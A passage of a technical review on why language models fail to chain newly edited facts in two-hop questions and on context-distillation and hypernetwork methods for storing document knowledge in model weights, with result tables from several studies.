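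When a single fact appears in training, the question names its subject, so the lower layers can look up the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the subject of the second fact is the bridge entity, which first appears as a hidden state partway up the network. The upper layers have to look up the second fact from that state, which training on single facts never required them to do.

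In the embryo example, this would mean that the lower layers can get from the word IGFBP3 to mecasermin, but the layers that receive IGFBP3 as a hidden state cannot. The second fact would then be the misplaced one, whereas Dai and colleagues focus on the state of "embryo", where the first fact has to become available. Zhang's account explains why copying a late state back to an earlier layer helps, since the lower layers can retrieve the second fact, but it doesn't explain why copying an early state forward helps.

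Two fixes support this explanation. Training only the upper layers further, on single facts presented as hidden states, substantially improved accuracy on the questions that the models had failed. Making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four also helped substantially, because a fact learned in one half is then available in the other. With shared weights, accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact had appeared on its own and 84% when both had. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, accuracy was 74% to 79% in the first case and 62% to 66% in the second. These were small models trained from scratch, and weight sharing is hard to add to a finished model.

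Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether a model works through a chain in order. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops about facts the models already knew. To read a hidden state, they copied it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe it in words. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity was readable at the subject's name (layer 5.6). The model seemed to have some information about the answer before it had worked out the steps.

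They didn't find this inversion on two-hop questions, the only kind of chain in Dai's study. A model also may not use the information that can be read from its states. Disturbing the early states at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing the subject in GPT-J, but much less in the stronger Llama 3. When a model knew every fact but answered wrongly, the researchers found that either its early layers had recalled too little about the later steps or its late attention layers had failed to pick out the answer. Neither problem comes from storing facts in the wrong layers.

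Larger models are better at chaining well-known facts without writing out intermediate steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%, with the help of meaningless extra tokens after the question. The models learned these facts in pretraining, where each one appears in many texts. Model size helped less with newly taught facts in Balesni's experiment, where GPT-4o, like the much smaller models, stayed at chance when both facts came from fine-tuning.

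## Edited facts: written as a word to say, not as a thing to reason about

An update to a model usually changes only one fact in a chain, and the model has to combine it with facts it learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues also tested this easier case, in a study first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on small sets of invented facts that link a made-up person to a real thing, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to her favourite programming language, Scala. Then they asked about the real thing without naming it, for example who created her favourite language.

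Without written reasoning, the models answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly, compared with chance-level results when both facts were invented. But they recalled more than 99% of the new facts and correctly answered about 65% of the direct questions about the real things, so reliably chaining the two steps would have given a score of about 64%.

In November 2026, Shi proposed an explanation. Fine-tuning trains a model to say the new word. But when a question describes the new thing without naming it, the model doesn't compute the hidden state it would compute on reading the name, and the next step needs that state.

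### Tests of what follows from a changed fact

Researchers first noticed the problem in model editing. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) took chains of two to four Wikidata facts that the model GPT-J could recall, changed one or more facts in each chain, and asked about the end of the chain. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, the model should now answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, where Pixar is based.

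GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly before any edit. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the changed facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions, or 19.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Fine-tuning did worse, at 1.5%, but this result is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can do, because the training changed only one layer, limited how far the weights could move, and left the model able to recall fewer than half of the changed facts.

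*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, the set of changed facts later used in *PropMEND*. It also found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts to match the change.

### Written answers and bridges

These tests mix very different kinds of question. One of the MQuAKE edits that Shi used states that gelato comes from Portugal. In a written-answer question, the answer is the word that training taught the model to produce. For example, the model might be asked which country the dessert sold in a gelateria comes from, and the answer is Portugal. In a bridge question, the model has to use that word to reach a different answer. If asked for the capital of gelato's country of origin, it must go through Portugal, the bridge entity, to reach Lisbon. The model already knew that Lisbon is Portugal's capital, and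 the edit never mentions Lisbon.

Shi used LoRA to teach each edit to three models of seven to eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B), training on one sentence and six paraphrases. The fine-tuned models answered 81% to 89% of the written-answer questions correctly, but only 30% of 213 bridge questions. They recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, and before fine-tuning the models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts that the bridge questions also needed. Before fine-tuning, they also answered a little over half of the same chains correctly when the chains used the original facts.

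Written-answer questions make up 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5-7B, so its overall score of 71% after fine-tuning hides most of the failure on bridge questions.

The high scores on written-answer questions may also overstate how well fine-tuning teaches a model to chain facts. After an edit, Qwen2.5-7B could still answer only 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly about other subjects of the same relation, and Llama 3 8B only 26%. A model that has become more likely to say "Portugal" whenever it is asked where something comes from will do well on written-answer questions, whether or not it can chain facts. Some mistakes on bridge questions show the same tendency. After an edit changed the Fireballs' country of origin to England, Qwen2.5-7B answered "England" when asked for the head of state of the country where the band originated. Between 25% and 56% of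 the wrong answers from ordinary fine-tuning and a rival method, CaKE, named the bridge entity in this way. Other wrong answers came from the old fact, such as "Rome" for the capital of the country where gelato originated.

### Where the model reads the bridge

In the question about the capital, the phrase "the country where gelato originated" takes the place of the word "Portugal". Shi wanted to know at which layers the model needs a usable representation of the country at the end of that phrase.

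The first experiment used the original models and true facts. Shi replaced the hidden state at the phrase's last token, one layer at a time, with the state the model computes for the entity's name in a neutral sentence ("This is about Italy" in the gelato case). In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing it at a layer between 2 and 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the entity. Replacing it at late layers didn't help, so an entity that appears only there comes too late for the model to use it.

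To find the layer at which the model stops reading the phrase, Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to the phrase's last token, from a chosen layer upwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, blocking from layer 24 preserved 99% of the correct answers, and blocking from layer 22 preserved 86%. Blocking from the early layers removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers, so more than half did not depend on this token. The model may have drawn on other words of the phrase, or it may have learned the whole chain from texts that mention both ends.

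Shi then measured how closely the phrase in a test question resembled the new entity:

$$D_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here *h*ₜ is the edited model's hidden state at layer *t*, at the last token of the phrase. The new entity is *o*, and *e*ₜ(*o*) is the state the original model computes for its name in the neutral sentence. A value of 0 means the two states are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, where reading ends, fine-tuning raised the median distance from 0.70 to 0.79, moving the phrase slightly further from "Portugal".

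The comparison with the old entity is less stark. Before any training, the phrase's state was closer to the new entity's than to the old entity's for 23% of the questions. Fine-tuning raised that share to 38%, so it shifted the balance a little. The 23% also shows that this measure is rough, since the original model had no reason to favour the new entity.

### Replacing one state

If only the state at the phrase is wrong, replacing it should be enough. Shi put the original model's state for the new entity into the fine-tuned models at that one token and one layer, and changed nothing else. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the bridge questions, worded as sentences to complete, rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. On the other two models it reached 35–51%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one in the same place never gave more than 20%.

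Shi's repair is strong evidence that the second step survives fine-tuning, since the model can still get from Portugal to Lisbon once something equivalent to "Portugal" is in place. It is weaker evidence about where the new fact is, because the replacement state comes from the original model reading the right name, which means the experimenter has supplied the result of the first step. In the self-patching experiments on biomedical facts, by contrast, every copied state came from the fine-tuned model's own run on the question. The repair places the fault between the two steps, and the near-perfect recall shows that the weights hold the fact in some form, but neither result shows that the weights can produce a usable state for it.

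### A loss for the phrase

The method that Shi built on this diagnosis, LEGIBLE, trains the phrase directly:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + w\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}})$$

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}, \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{s' \in S'} \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s')) - h_t^{0}(d(s'))\rVert^2}{\lVert h_t^{0}(d(s'))\rVert^2}$$

*L*_LM is the usual next-token loss on the edited sentence and its paraphrases. The subject of the edit is *s* (gelato), and *d*(*s*) is a noun phrase that refers to the new answer through the subject, such as "the country of origin of gelato". The state *h*ₜ(*d*(*s*)) is taken from the model being trained, at layer *t* and the last token of that phrase. As in the distance measure, *e*ₜ(*o*) is the original model's state for the new entity's name, so *L*_read pulls the phrase's state towards the original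 model's state for "Portugal". Training averages *L*_read over four phrases.

*L*_keep protects specificity by keeping the states for phrases about other foods close to their original values. *S*′ is a set of three other subjects with the same relation, and *h*ₜ⁰ is the original model's state at layer *t*, where reading ends. That layer is 24 for Qwen2.5-7B, 18 for Llama 3 8B and 26 for Qwen3-8B. The weight *w* is 3. The model generates the noun phrases itself, and the training data contains no two-hop questions.

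Shi compared LEGIBLE with methods based on other explanations of the failure. CaKE (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds practice questions that make the model use the new fact. Another method, which follows *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026), has the model practise on questions it wrote itself. LRSD, the training method from the biomedical experiments, pulls an entity's middle-layer state towards its late-layer state. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, rewrites early MLP layers while trying to leave other facts unchanged.

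| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, bridge questions (%) | Llama 3 8B, bridge questions (%) | Qwen3-8B, bridge questions (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, other facts of the same relation kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| Self-written practice questions | 34 | 38 | 38 | 43 |
| LRSD | 23 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
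| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 | 98 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 66 |

With LEGIBLE, the distance at layer 24 fell to 0.16, but the loss minimises nearly the same quantity, so this only confirms that training worked. Accuracy is a better test, and LEGIBLE chained the edited facts more often than the original models chained their own. The scoring was generous, because it accepted the right name anywhere in a short output and in either of two wordings. Under a stricter score that rejected any output naming the bridge entity or the old answer, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 50% with LEGIBLE, and the original model fell to 35%. LEGIBLE also scored 69% on the three quarters of questions that contained none of the trained phrases, so its advantage doesn't depend on those phrases.

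Facts a model learned before any editing may have the same problem in a milder form. Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5-7B on true facts it had already learned, so the training added no information. Accuracy on follow-up questions about relations absent from training rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%.

The results carried over to two other tests. On the RippleEdits questions in which the new item serves as a bridge, accuracy was 49% to 63% with LEGIBLE and 29% to 31% with CaKE. On an 18-set version of the test with invented people and real things, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the real thing was named outright.

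### What the phrase has to resemble

Balesni and colleagues had suspected this kind of mismatch. They argued that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce Hay as an output, but a two-hop question needs Hay, the bridge entity, as an input to the next lookup. They tried two additional losses on the model's state at the phrase describing the bridge entity. One trained the state to predict the entity's name, and the other trained it to resemble the name's input vector. Neither loss helped. The models learned to identify the bridge entities in training questions but not in new ones.

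Shi repeated the comparison, changing only the target. Pulling the phrase towards the vector that makes a model output the new word gave 22% to 23% on the bridge questions, and pulling it towards the word's input vector gave 25% to 27%. The target that works is the state the model reaches after many layers of processing the name in a sentence, so the input vector fails as well.

In another variant, Shi pulled the state at the phrase towards the one it has when the new fact is in the prompt. This gave 25%, 32% and 25% on the three models, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a model with the fact in its prompt can get the country by attending to the statement itself, so the state at the phrase doesn't have to encode it.

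AlphaEdit is an exception to the claim about training, because it never targets the phrase and still scores about as well as the original models on bridge questions. It changes what the early layers produce for the word "gelato", and the phrase comes to resemble the new entity in 68% of layers 2 to 24. Across 18 methods and variants on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of layers with this resemblance correlated with accuracy at 0.95, though many of the 18 are versions of LEGIBLE with different strengths or targets. But AlphaEdit depends on the question naming the edited subject, and its accuracy drops to between 2% and 12% when that subject is the unnamed bridge. The CaKE paper had predicted this for ROME and similar methods, since the bridge entity may appear only after the edited layers.

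### The case for missing practice

Yao and colleagues interpret the failure differently. They looked at two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong although it knew both facts, and checked whether the bridge entity was readable from the hidden state at the end of the question. It was readable in 67.8% of cases when the model answered correctly, but in only 17.7% when the model never used the second fact successfully in any two-hop question. When the model could use the second fact for some subjects but not for others, the bridge entity was readable in 59.8% of cases, and Yao and colleagues think its signal was too weak.

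Their remedy is training data that forces the model to use the new fact. In one exercise, three people wear red, blue and green, and the model has to name the country of citizenship of the one in green, who is the edited person. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to say which page mentions the edited person's country. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the exercises don't reveal the test answers.

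On MQuAKE, CaKE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy to 57.3%, while LoRA trained on the plain statement of the fact reached 27.6%. But the LoRA model answered only 66.0% of the single-step questions correctly, compared with 90.6% for the CaKE model, so much of the gap may exist because the CaKE model learned the facts better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, LoRA learned the single steps almost as well as CaKE, and CaKE's lead shrank from 30 points to 12. Shi's ordinary fine-tuning, with its six paraphrases, came within 4 points of CaKE's overall score on Qwen2.5-7B. CaKE had no consistent advantage on bridge questions.

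Gao and colleagues have stronger evidence that practice in using a new fact helps. They wrote each changed fact into a short background story and had the model write questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. The model answered these with the story in its prompt, and they then trained a copy to give the same answers without the story. Qwen3-32B trained this way scored 89.0% on MQuAKE without written reasoning at test time. It scored 36.0% when the training questions asked for the new fact directly, and 23.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

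Shi's version of the method gained only 4 to 8 points over ordinary fine-tuning on bridge questions. Several differences could explain this. Shi's models were about a quarter of the size, and they trained on about five questions per edit that the model wrote itself and answered with the bare fact in the prompt. Gao and colleagues found that stories worked better than bare facts, partly because a bare fact made the model treat the change as a temporary instruction. Gao's score also mixes bridge questions with others, including chains with up to four changed facts. And the questions a model writes about a fact's consequences may cover some of the consequences in the test, as they did in the invented-news experiments. In that case the model has learned more answers but may not have become better at reasoning from the fact.

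Written reasoning usually helps models answer chained questions, but it could lower their accuracy on edited facts. After Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B only on final answers, letting it reason lowered its score on the same questions from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one example, it recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled it fictional and went back to its earlier knowledge. Training on the reasoning as well as the answers raised accuracy with written reasoning to 83.0%. The problem hardly arose for plausible changes, such as a new company head.

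### Why LRSD did worse than fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues based LRSD on the view that fine-tuning stores facts in the wrong layers, and the method helped in their experiments. In Shi's experiments, it scored below ordinary fine-tuning on all three models. The two tests have little in common beyond the two-hop format.

| | Original test of LRSD | Test against LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in one training run | 1,000 | One edited case |
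| The two facts of a chain | Both new to the model | One changed, one known from pretraining |
| Training text | One question and answer per fact | One sentence and six paraphrases |
| Model size (parameters) | 1 to 3 billion | 7 to 8 billion |
| Counted as correct | The whole output matches the answer | The answer appears in a short output, in either of two wordings |
| Check on other knowledge | None | Other facts of the same relation, and unrelated facts |

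The last row probably matters most. In Shi's test, after LRSD, Qwen2.5-7B kept 55% of the unrelated facts it had known and Llama 3 8B kept 7%. A bridge question needs an old fact, for instance that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, so a method that erases old facts will fail it even if it handles the new one well. Llama 3 8B also had the lowest accuracy on bridge questions. In the original test, both facts were in the training data, so damage to older knowledge would hardly have lowered the score. Shi's test also used LRSD's published strength, which Dai and colleagues had chosen for much larger batches of facts, and editing one fact at a time may need a weaker setting.

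The poor scores are therefore evidence against LRSD as a way to edit single facts, but little evidence about whether fine-tuning misplaces knowledge. Applying self-patching to the models that Shi fine-tuned would test this directly. If some layer already held a usable state for the new country, copying it into the middle layers should produce Lisbon without the original model. If no layer did, Shi's account would be better, because there would be no usable state to copy.

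### Training only the circuit

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, also suspect that the problem lies in the routes between components. They compared the circuit for a two-hop question with the circuit for its second fact alone, and found that the extra components were mostly in the middle and late layers. Their method, MCircKE, finds the several thousand connections that matter most for a chain, then applies LoRA only to the weight matrices in the circuit they form.

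On GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, MCircKE answered 50.4% of the MQuAKE questions correctly, against 35.0% for CaKE and 24.1% for LoRA on all layers. On the larger GPT-J, it led CaKE by only 3 percentage points. MCircKE trained only on the edited facts. Adding CaKE's practice questions lowered its two-hop accuracy on GPT-2 Large from 67.9% to 54.1%, although it helped with four-hop questions. The two-hop result counts against the view that edited models fail for lack of practice.

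However, the method has an advantage that an ordinary update would lack. Zhao and colleagues find the circuit by running the model on the chained question itself, with the original facts, so they know which consequence matters before they edit. The scores also don't separate bridge questions from written-answer questions, and on GPT-2 Large the edited model got more two-hop questions right than single-step ones (64.9%). Chaining recalled facts would not normally produce that pattern.

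### Bridges the model has never met

LEGIBLE needs the original model's state for an entity to be a good target. The state for "Portugal" supports the step to Lisbon because the model learned a great deal about Portugal in pretraining. For an invented person, or an obscure protein like those in the biomedical chains, the state gives little support for the next step, and the second fact is itself new. Shi limits the diagnosis to bridge entities that the model already knows.

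When both facts are new, the model must also learn to look up the second one from a hidden state. Zhang and colleagues found that training on single facts does not teach this. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) restored chaining in small models trained on artificial facts by adding the trivial task of mapping each bridge entity to itself. This ties the entity's form as an output to its form as an input, which is close to what Balesni and colleagues thought was missing. No one has shown that it works in a large pretrained model.

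Even with familiar bridge entities, LEGIBLE probably does not close the gap between weights and prompt. Shi also tried it on the invented stories from *PropMEND*, whose bridge entities are real. LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 8% to 34%, and from 4% to 21% on unfamiliar kinds of entities and relations. With the story in its prompt, a much smaller Qwen model that had some extra training on the background facts scored 63.1% and 51.9% on such questions.

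## Training a model to imitate itself with the text in view

Shi's attempt to copy the effect of a prompt into one hidden state did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Context distillation copies the prompt's effect on the model's outputs instead.

The method uses two copies of one model. The teacher is the original model with the text in its prompt. The student gets the same question or sentence without the text, and training changes the student's weights until its predictions resemble the teacher's. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q* over the next word *w*, it is

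$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss adds it up over the tokens of a continuation *y*:

$$L(\theta') = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

As before, *d* is the text, *x* is the question or the start of a sentence, θ is the original weights, and θ′ is the weights being trained. The symbol *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens of the continuation before position *t*.

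Suppose the text says that *Dracula* is a drama horror series, and the model has to continue the sentence "Dracula makes me" with one of three words. The probabilities in the table are made up.

| Next word | Teacher (*p*) | Student (*q*) | *p* log(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scared | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.95 |
| hungry | 0.10 | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| athletic | 0.10 | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| Total | | | 2.63 |

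Training lowers the total by making "scared" more likely, which next-token loss on the definition can do only as a side effect. If the sentence went on to mention Tuesday, the definition would make Tuesday no more likely than any other day. The teacher and student would make nearly the same predictions there, so the loss would be close to zero, whereas next-token loss would still train the model to predict "Tuesday". Context distillation therefore trains the student to predict what follows from the text, and only where the text changes the prediction. It also trains the student to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

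### Entity definitions in 2023

Askell and colleagues used context distillation in 2021 to build a fixed prompt into a model's weights. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied it to the definitions of new entities. A language model wrote five continuations of each definition, and the loss covered only the tokens after the entity's name. Before the name appears, the student has no information about which entity the sentence describes, so training on those earlier tokens would change its predictions in general.

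On the 2022 edition of ECBD, distillation produced 63% of the perplexity improvement that GPT-Neo got from having the definition in its prompt, and fine-tuning produced 27%. On Entity Inferences, distillation raised GPT-Neo's accuracy to 65.9%, above the 60.0% it scored with the definition in its prompt. GPT-3.5 wrote the continuations used for that distillation and may have added facts of its own. When GPT-Neo wrote the continuations itself, it scored 61.8%. Accuracy on other entities fell by 1.6 points, about a tenth of the drop after fine-tuning.

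As a control, the researchers replaced the continuations with sentences about other entities, adding only the right name at the front, while the teacher still had the right definition. Perplexity fell by 4.3 points, compared with 5.7 points with the proper continuations. When the teacher had a wrong definition but the student trained on the right continuations, perplexity rose by 2.6 points. Most of the learning therefore came from the teacher's predictions, and the sentences mainly served as text on which to make them.

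Fine-tuning on the same continuations had not helped on ECBD. But in that comparison the definition came before each continuation during training, which produces contextual shadowing, so the result doesn't show how much of distillation's benefit came from the teacher's probabilities.

Distillation was weaker than fine-tuning at overriding known facts. In the test with false statements about subjects such as the Eiffel Tower, GPT2-XL preferred the false answer for 68.0% of reworded prompts after distillation, far fewer than after fine-tuning. Distillation also did less damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects, though the damage was still large.

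### Letting the start of a document teach the rest

Writing continuations takes time, and real documents already contain sentences that follow from earlier ones. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses those sentences instead, in a method called DiSC (distillation via split contexts). The method picks five sentences in a document. For each one, the teacher reads everything up to that sentence, the student reads the sentence alone, and the loss compares their predictions for the sentence's words. One pass through each model covers all five sentences.

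The researchers tested DiSC on Li and Goyal's simulated news, a set of 5,000 passages that contradict models' existing knowledge. The table gives accuracy on 500 four-option questions. For the columns marked "abilities kept", they chose the learning rate that gave the highest score without lowering performance in instruction following, mathematics or programming by more than about five points.

| Model (accuracy, %) | Before training | Fine-tuning, highest score | Fine-tuning, abilities kept | 2023 distillation, abilities kept | DiSC, abilities kept |
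|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 40.9 | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 35.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 35.4 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

The untrained models mostly score below the 25% expected from guessing because the wrong options include outdated facts. DiSC gets the best score under the limit for every model, but the models still get more than half of the questions wrong. These questions test recall, not the reasoning that Li and Goyal's models had failed at. The comparison also doesn't test the models with the passage in the prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between prompt and weights remains.

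On 209 biomedical questions, DiSC again scored highest among the methods that preserved the models' other abilities. For two of the four models, it beat fine-tuning by only about one percentage point, or two or three questions.

DiSC's clearest benefit is that the model keeps more of its other abilities. Fine-tuning for the highest score cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 49.9% to 24.5%, and its score for following instructions from 80.7% to 65.8%. With DiSC, the scores were 44.3% and 77.7%. Fine-tuning mostly harmed skills that the models had gained after pretraining, when they were trained to follow instructions and solve problems. It improved Qwen3-8B's general reasoning, which had been better in the pretrained version. Next-token loss seems to pull a model back towards its pretrained state.

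DiSC may do less harm because its targets are the model's own predictions, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. How much training changed a model's predictions did not reliably predict how much the model forgot.

Because DiSC splits documents, it trains the student even on sentences that begin with "She" and never name the person the fact is about. The 2023 method avoided this problem.

### Letting the student write the answers

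In all these methods, the student learns to continue text that someone else wrote, but at test time it has to continue its own, mistakes included. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student writes an answer without the text, and the teacher then scores each token with the text in view. The paper also reverses the divergence to *D*_KL(*q* ‖ *p*), which mainly penalises the student for words to which the teacher gives low probability.

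Their texts were lessons and instructions, not documents. The lessons were general ones that a model had written down after solving problems, such as to look for repeating patterns in modular arithmetic. The instructions were long, and each was for a medical or safety task.

| Task and model (accuracy, %) | No text | Text in the prompt | Distillation on the teacher's answers | Distillation on the student's answers |
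|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, a grid game, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |

The gap is negative in every row, and scores for following instructions fell by less than one point in the mathematics and game tests. But the student also practised on up to 6,400 problems or games that the prompted model did not have. The games had 128 test cases, so the student's lead over the teacher is four games in Frozen Lake and three in Sokoban. Ye and colleagues saved each model every two steps and kept the version with the best test score. They did not compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning.

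The method does much worse when the text contains facts that the student can't guess. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, showed this with a list of 64 keys and random codes, and traced the drop in performance to two causes.

One cause is the reversed divergence, which pushes only weakly on words that the student gives a low probability, and new facts consist of such words. In the *Dracula* example, the original loss pushes up the score of "scared" with a strength of 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, the teacher's probability minus the student's. The reversed loss multiplies its push by the student's probability for the word, which gives about 0.10. If the student's probability were 0.001, the push would be about 0.80 with the original loss and 0.008 with the reversed one.

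The other cause is that the student trains on its own text. If the right code is ABCD and the student writes X first, the teacher's later corrections all apply to a code that begins with X, so the student can't learn B until it gets A right. Even with the original divergence restored, training on the student's answers still failed once codes grew longer than a few dozen tokens, while training on the teacher's answers kept working.

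Cho and colleagues then taught models real documents, one at a time, through questions and answers. The table shows scores out of 100 for answers about 20 research papers (QASPER), based on word overlap, and 20 biomedical articles (BioASQ), based on how high the right answer ranked.

| Test and model | No document | Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Distillation, student's answers | Distillation, fresh teacher answers | Adaptive method | Document in the prompt |
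|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8 | 48.5 | 39.0 | 51.5 | 55.8 | 76.4 |
| QASPER, Qwen3-8B | 15.7 | 37.3 | 30.2 | 43.0 | 44.2 | 70.1 |
| BioASQ, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.1 | 44.6 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 74.8 |
| BioASQ, Qwen3-8B | 15.1 | 37.3 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 71.3 |

In the adaptive method, the student generates the text except at tokens where its predictions differ strongly from the teacher's. At those tokens, the teacher generates instead and training uses the original divergence. The method closes half to two thirds of the gap between having no document and having the document in the prompt. It scores one to four points higher than simply training on fresh teacher answers.

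Fine-tuning in this table uses only the words the teacher chose, not its full probabilities. When all methods used a fixed set of teacher answers, fine-tuning scored higher than distillation for Llama (48.5 against 44.2 on QASPER) but lower for Qwen3 (37.3 against 40.9). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on answers to questions about a document, as it did with self-generated question-answer pairs about invented news, and adding the probabilities helps less reliably.

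### Networks that write the weight change

Distilling each document separately takes minutes. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, can learn to do this in one pass. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork by context distillation on about three million passages. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, reads a new document once, and the hypernetwork converts the hidden states at each layer into a LoRA add-on for that layer. Gemma then answers questions without the document.

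On SQuAD, whose questions can usually be answered by copying a phrase from a short passage, the adapted model reached about 82% of the score it had with the passage in its prompt. The figure was 91% on ROPES, which tests applying a passage to a new situation, and 66% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. On two of three sets of long documents, it was about half. In a test on 100 SQuAD questions, producing the add-on took under a tenth of a second, while distilling each passage through 100 generated questions took over ten minutes and scored lower.

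Halfway through training, a version of the hypernetwork trained with next-token loss reached 76% on SQuAD, and the distilled version reached 82%. Neither was compared with ordinary fine-tuning on each document.

The add-on also made the model worse at questions unrelated to the document. When the "document" was a single line telling the model to be a useful assistant, the model's score on SQuAD questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10, while ordinary context distillation left it at 0.21. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training was.

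Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, built a larger hypernetwork, CLIK, that generates the add-ons for all layers together so they can fit one another. They trained it on web text and tested it with Qwen3-4B, instructing the model to output only the answer. They also retrained Doc-to-LoRA on the same data. Scores measure word overlap with the right answer.

| Test | No text | Doc-to-LoRA | CLIK | Text in the prompt | Share of the distance CLIK closes |
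|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPES | 35.6 | 12.1 | 49.4 | 57.1 | 64% |
| SQuAD | 15.1 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 71.1 | 56% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 15.5 | 10.2 | 29.2 | 47.5 | 43% |
| MuSiQue | 6.5 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 31% |
| DROP | 7.6 | 7.8 | 14.3 | 37.1 | 23% |
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 15.3 | 28.7 | 65.2 | 18% |

Doc-to-LoRA's scores look far worse here than in its own tests, mainly because it didn't follow the instruction to be brief. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the right words, compared with 90% when the text was in the prompt, but most of what it wrote was unnecessary. CLIK does better partly because it does less damage to the model's ability to follow that instruction.

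The remaining gap is largest on DROP and on two of the three tests that require combining several facts (MuSiQue and HotpotQA). The model is told to output only the answer, so it has to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps, which is hardest when the facts are stored in the weights.

Overlap scores may also reflect what the model already knew, so Zhong and colleagues wrote passages about invented entities. The model answered 91.4% of the questions with the passage in its prompt, 67.4% with CLIK and 1.3% with neither. When a passage contradicted a famous fact, the model followed the passage 84.7% of the time with the text in its prompt and 56.1% with CLIK. With CLIK, it gave the old fact 32.4% of the time. It kept 96.4% of its original accuracy on unrelated general questions. Zhong and colleagues did not compare CLIK with fine-tuning on each passage.

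### What each route can hold

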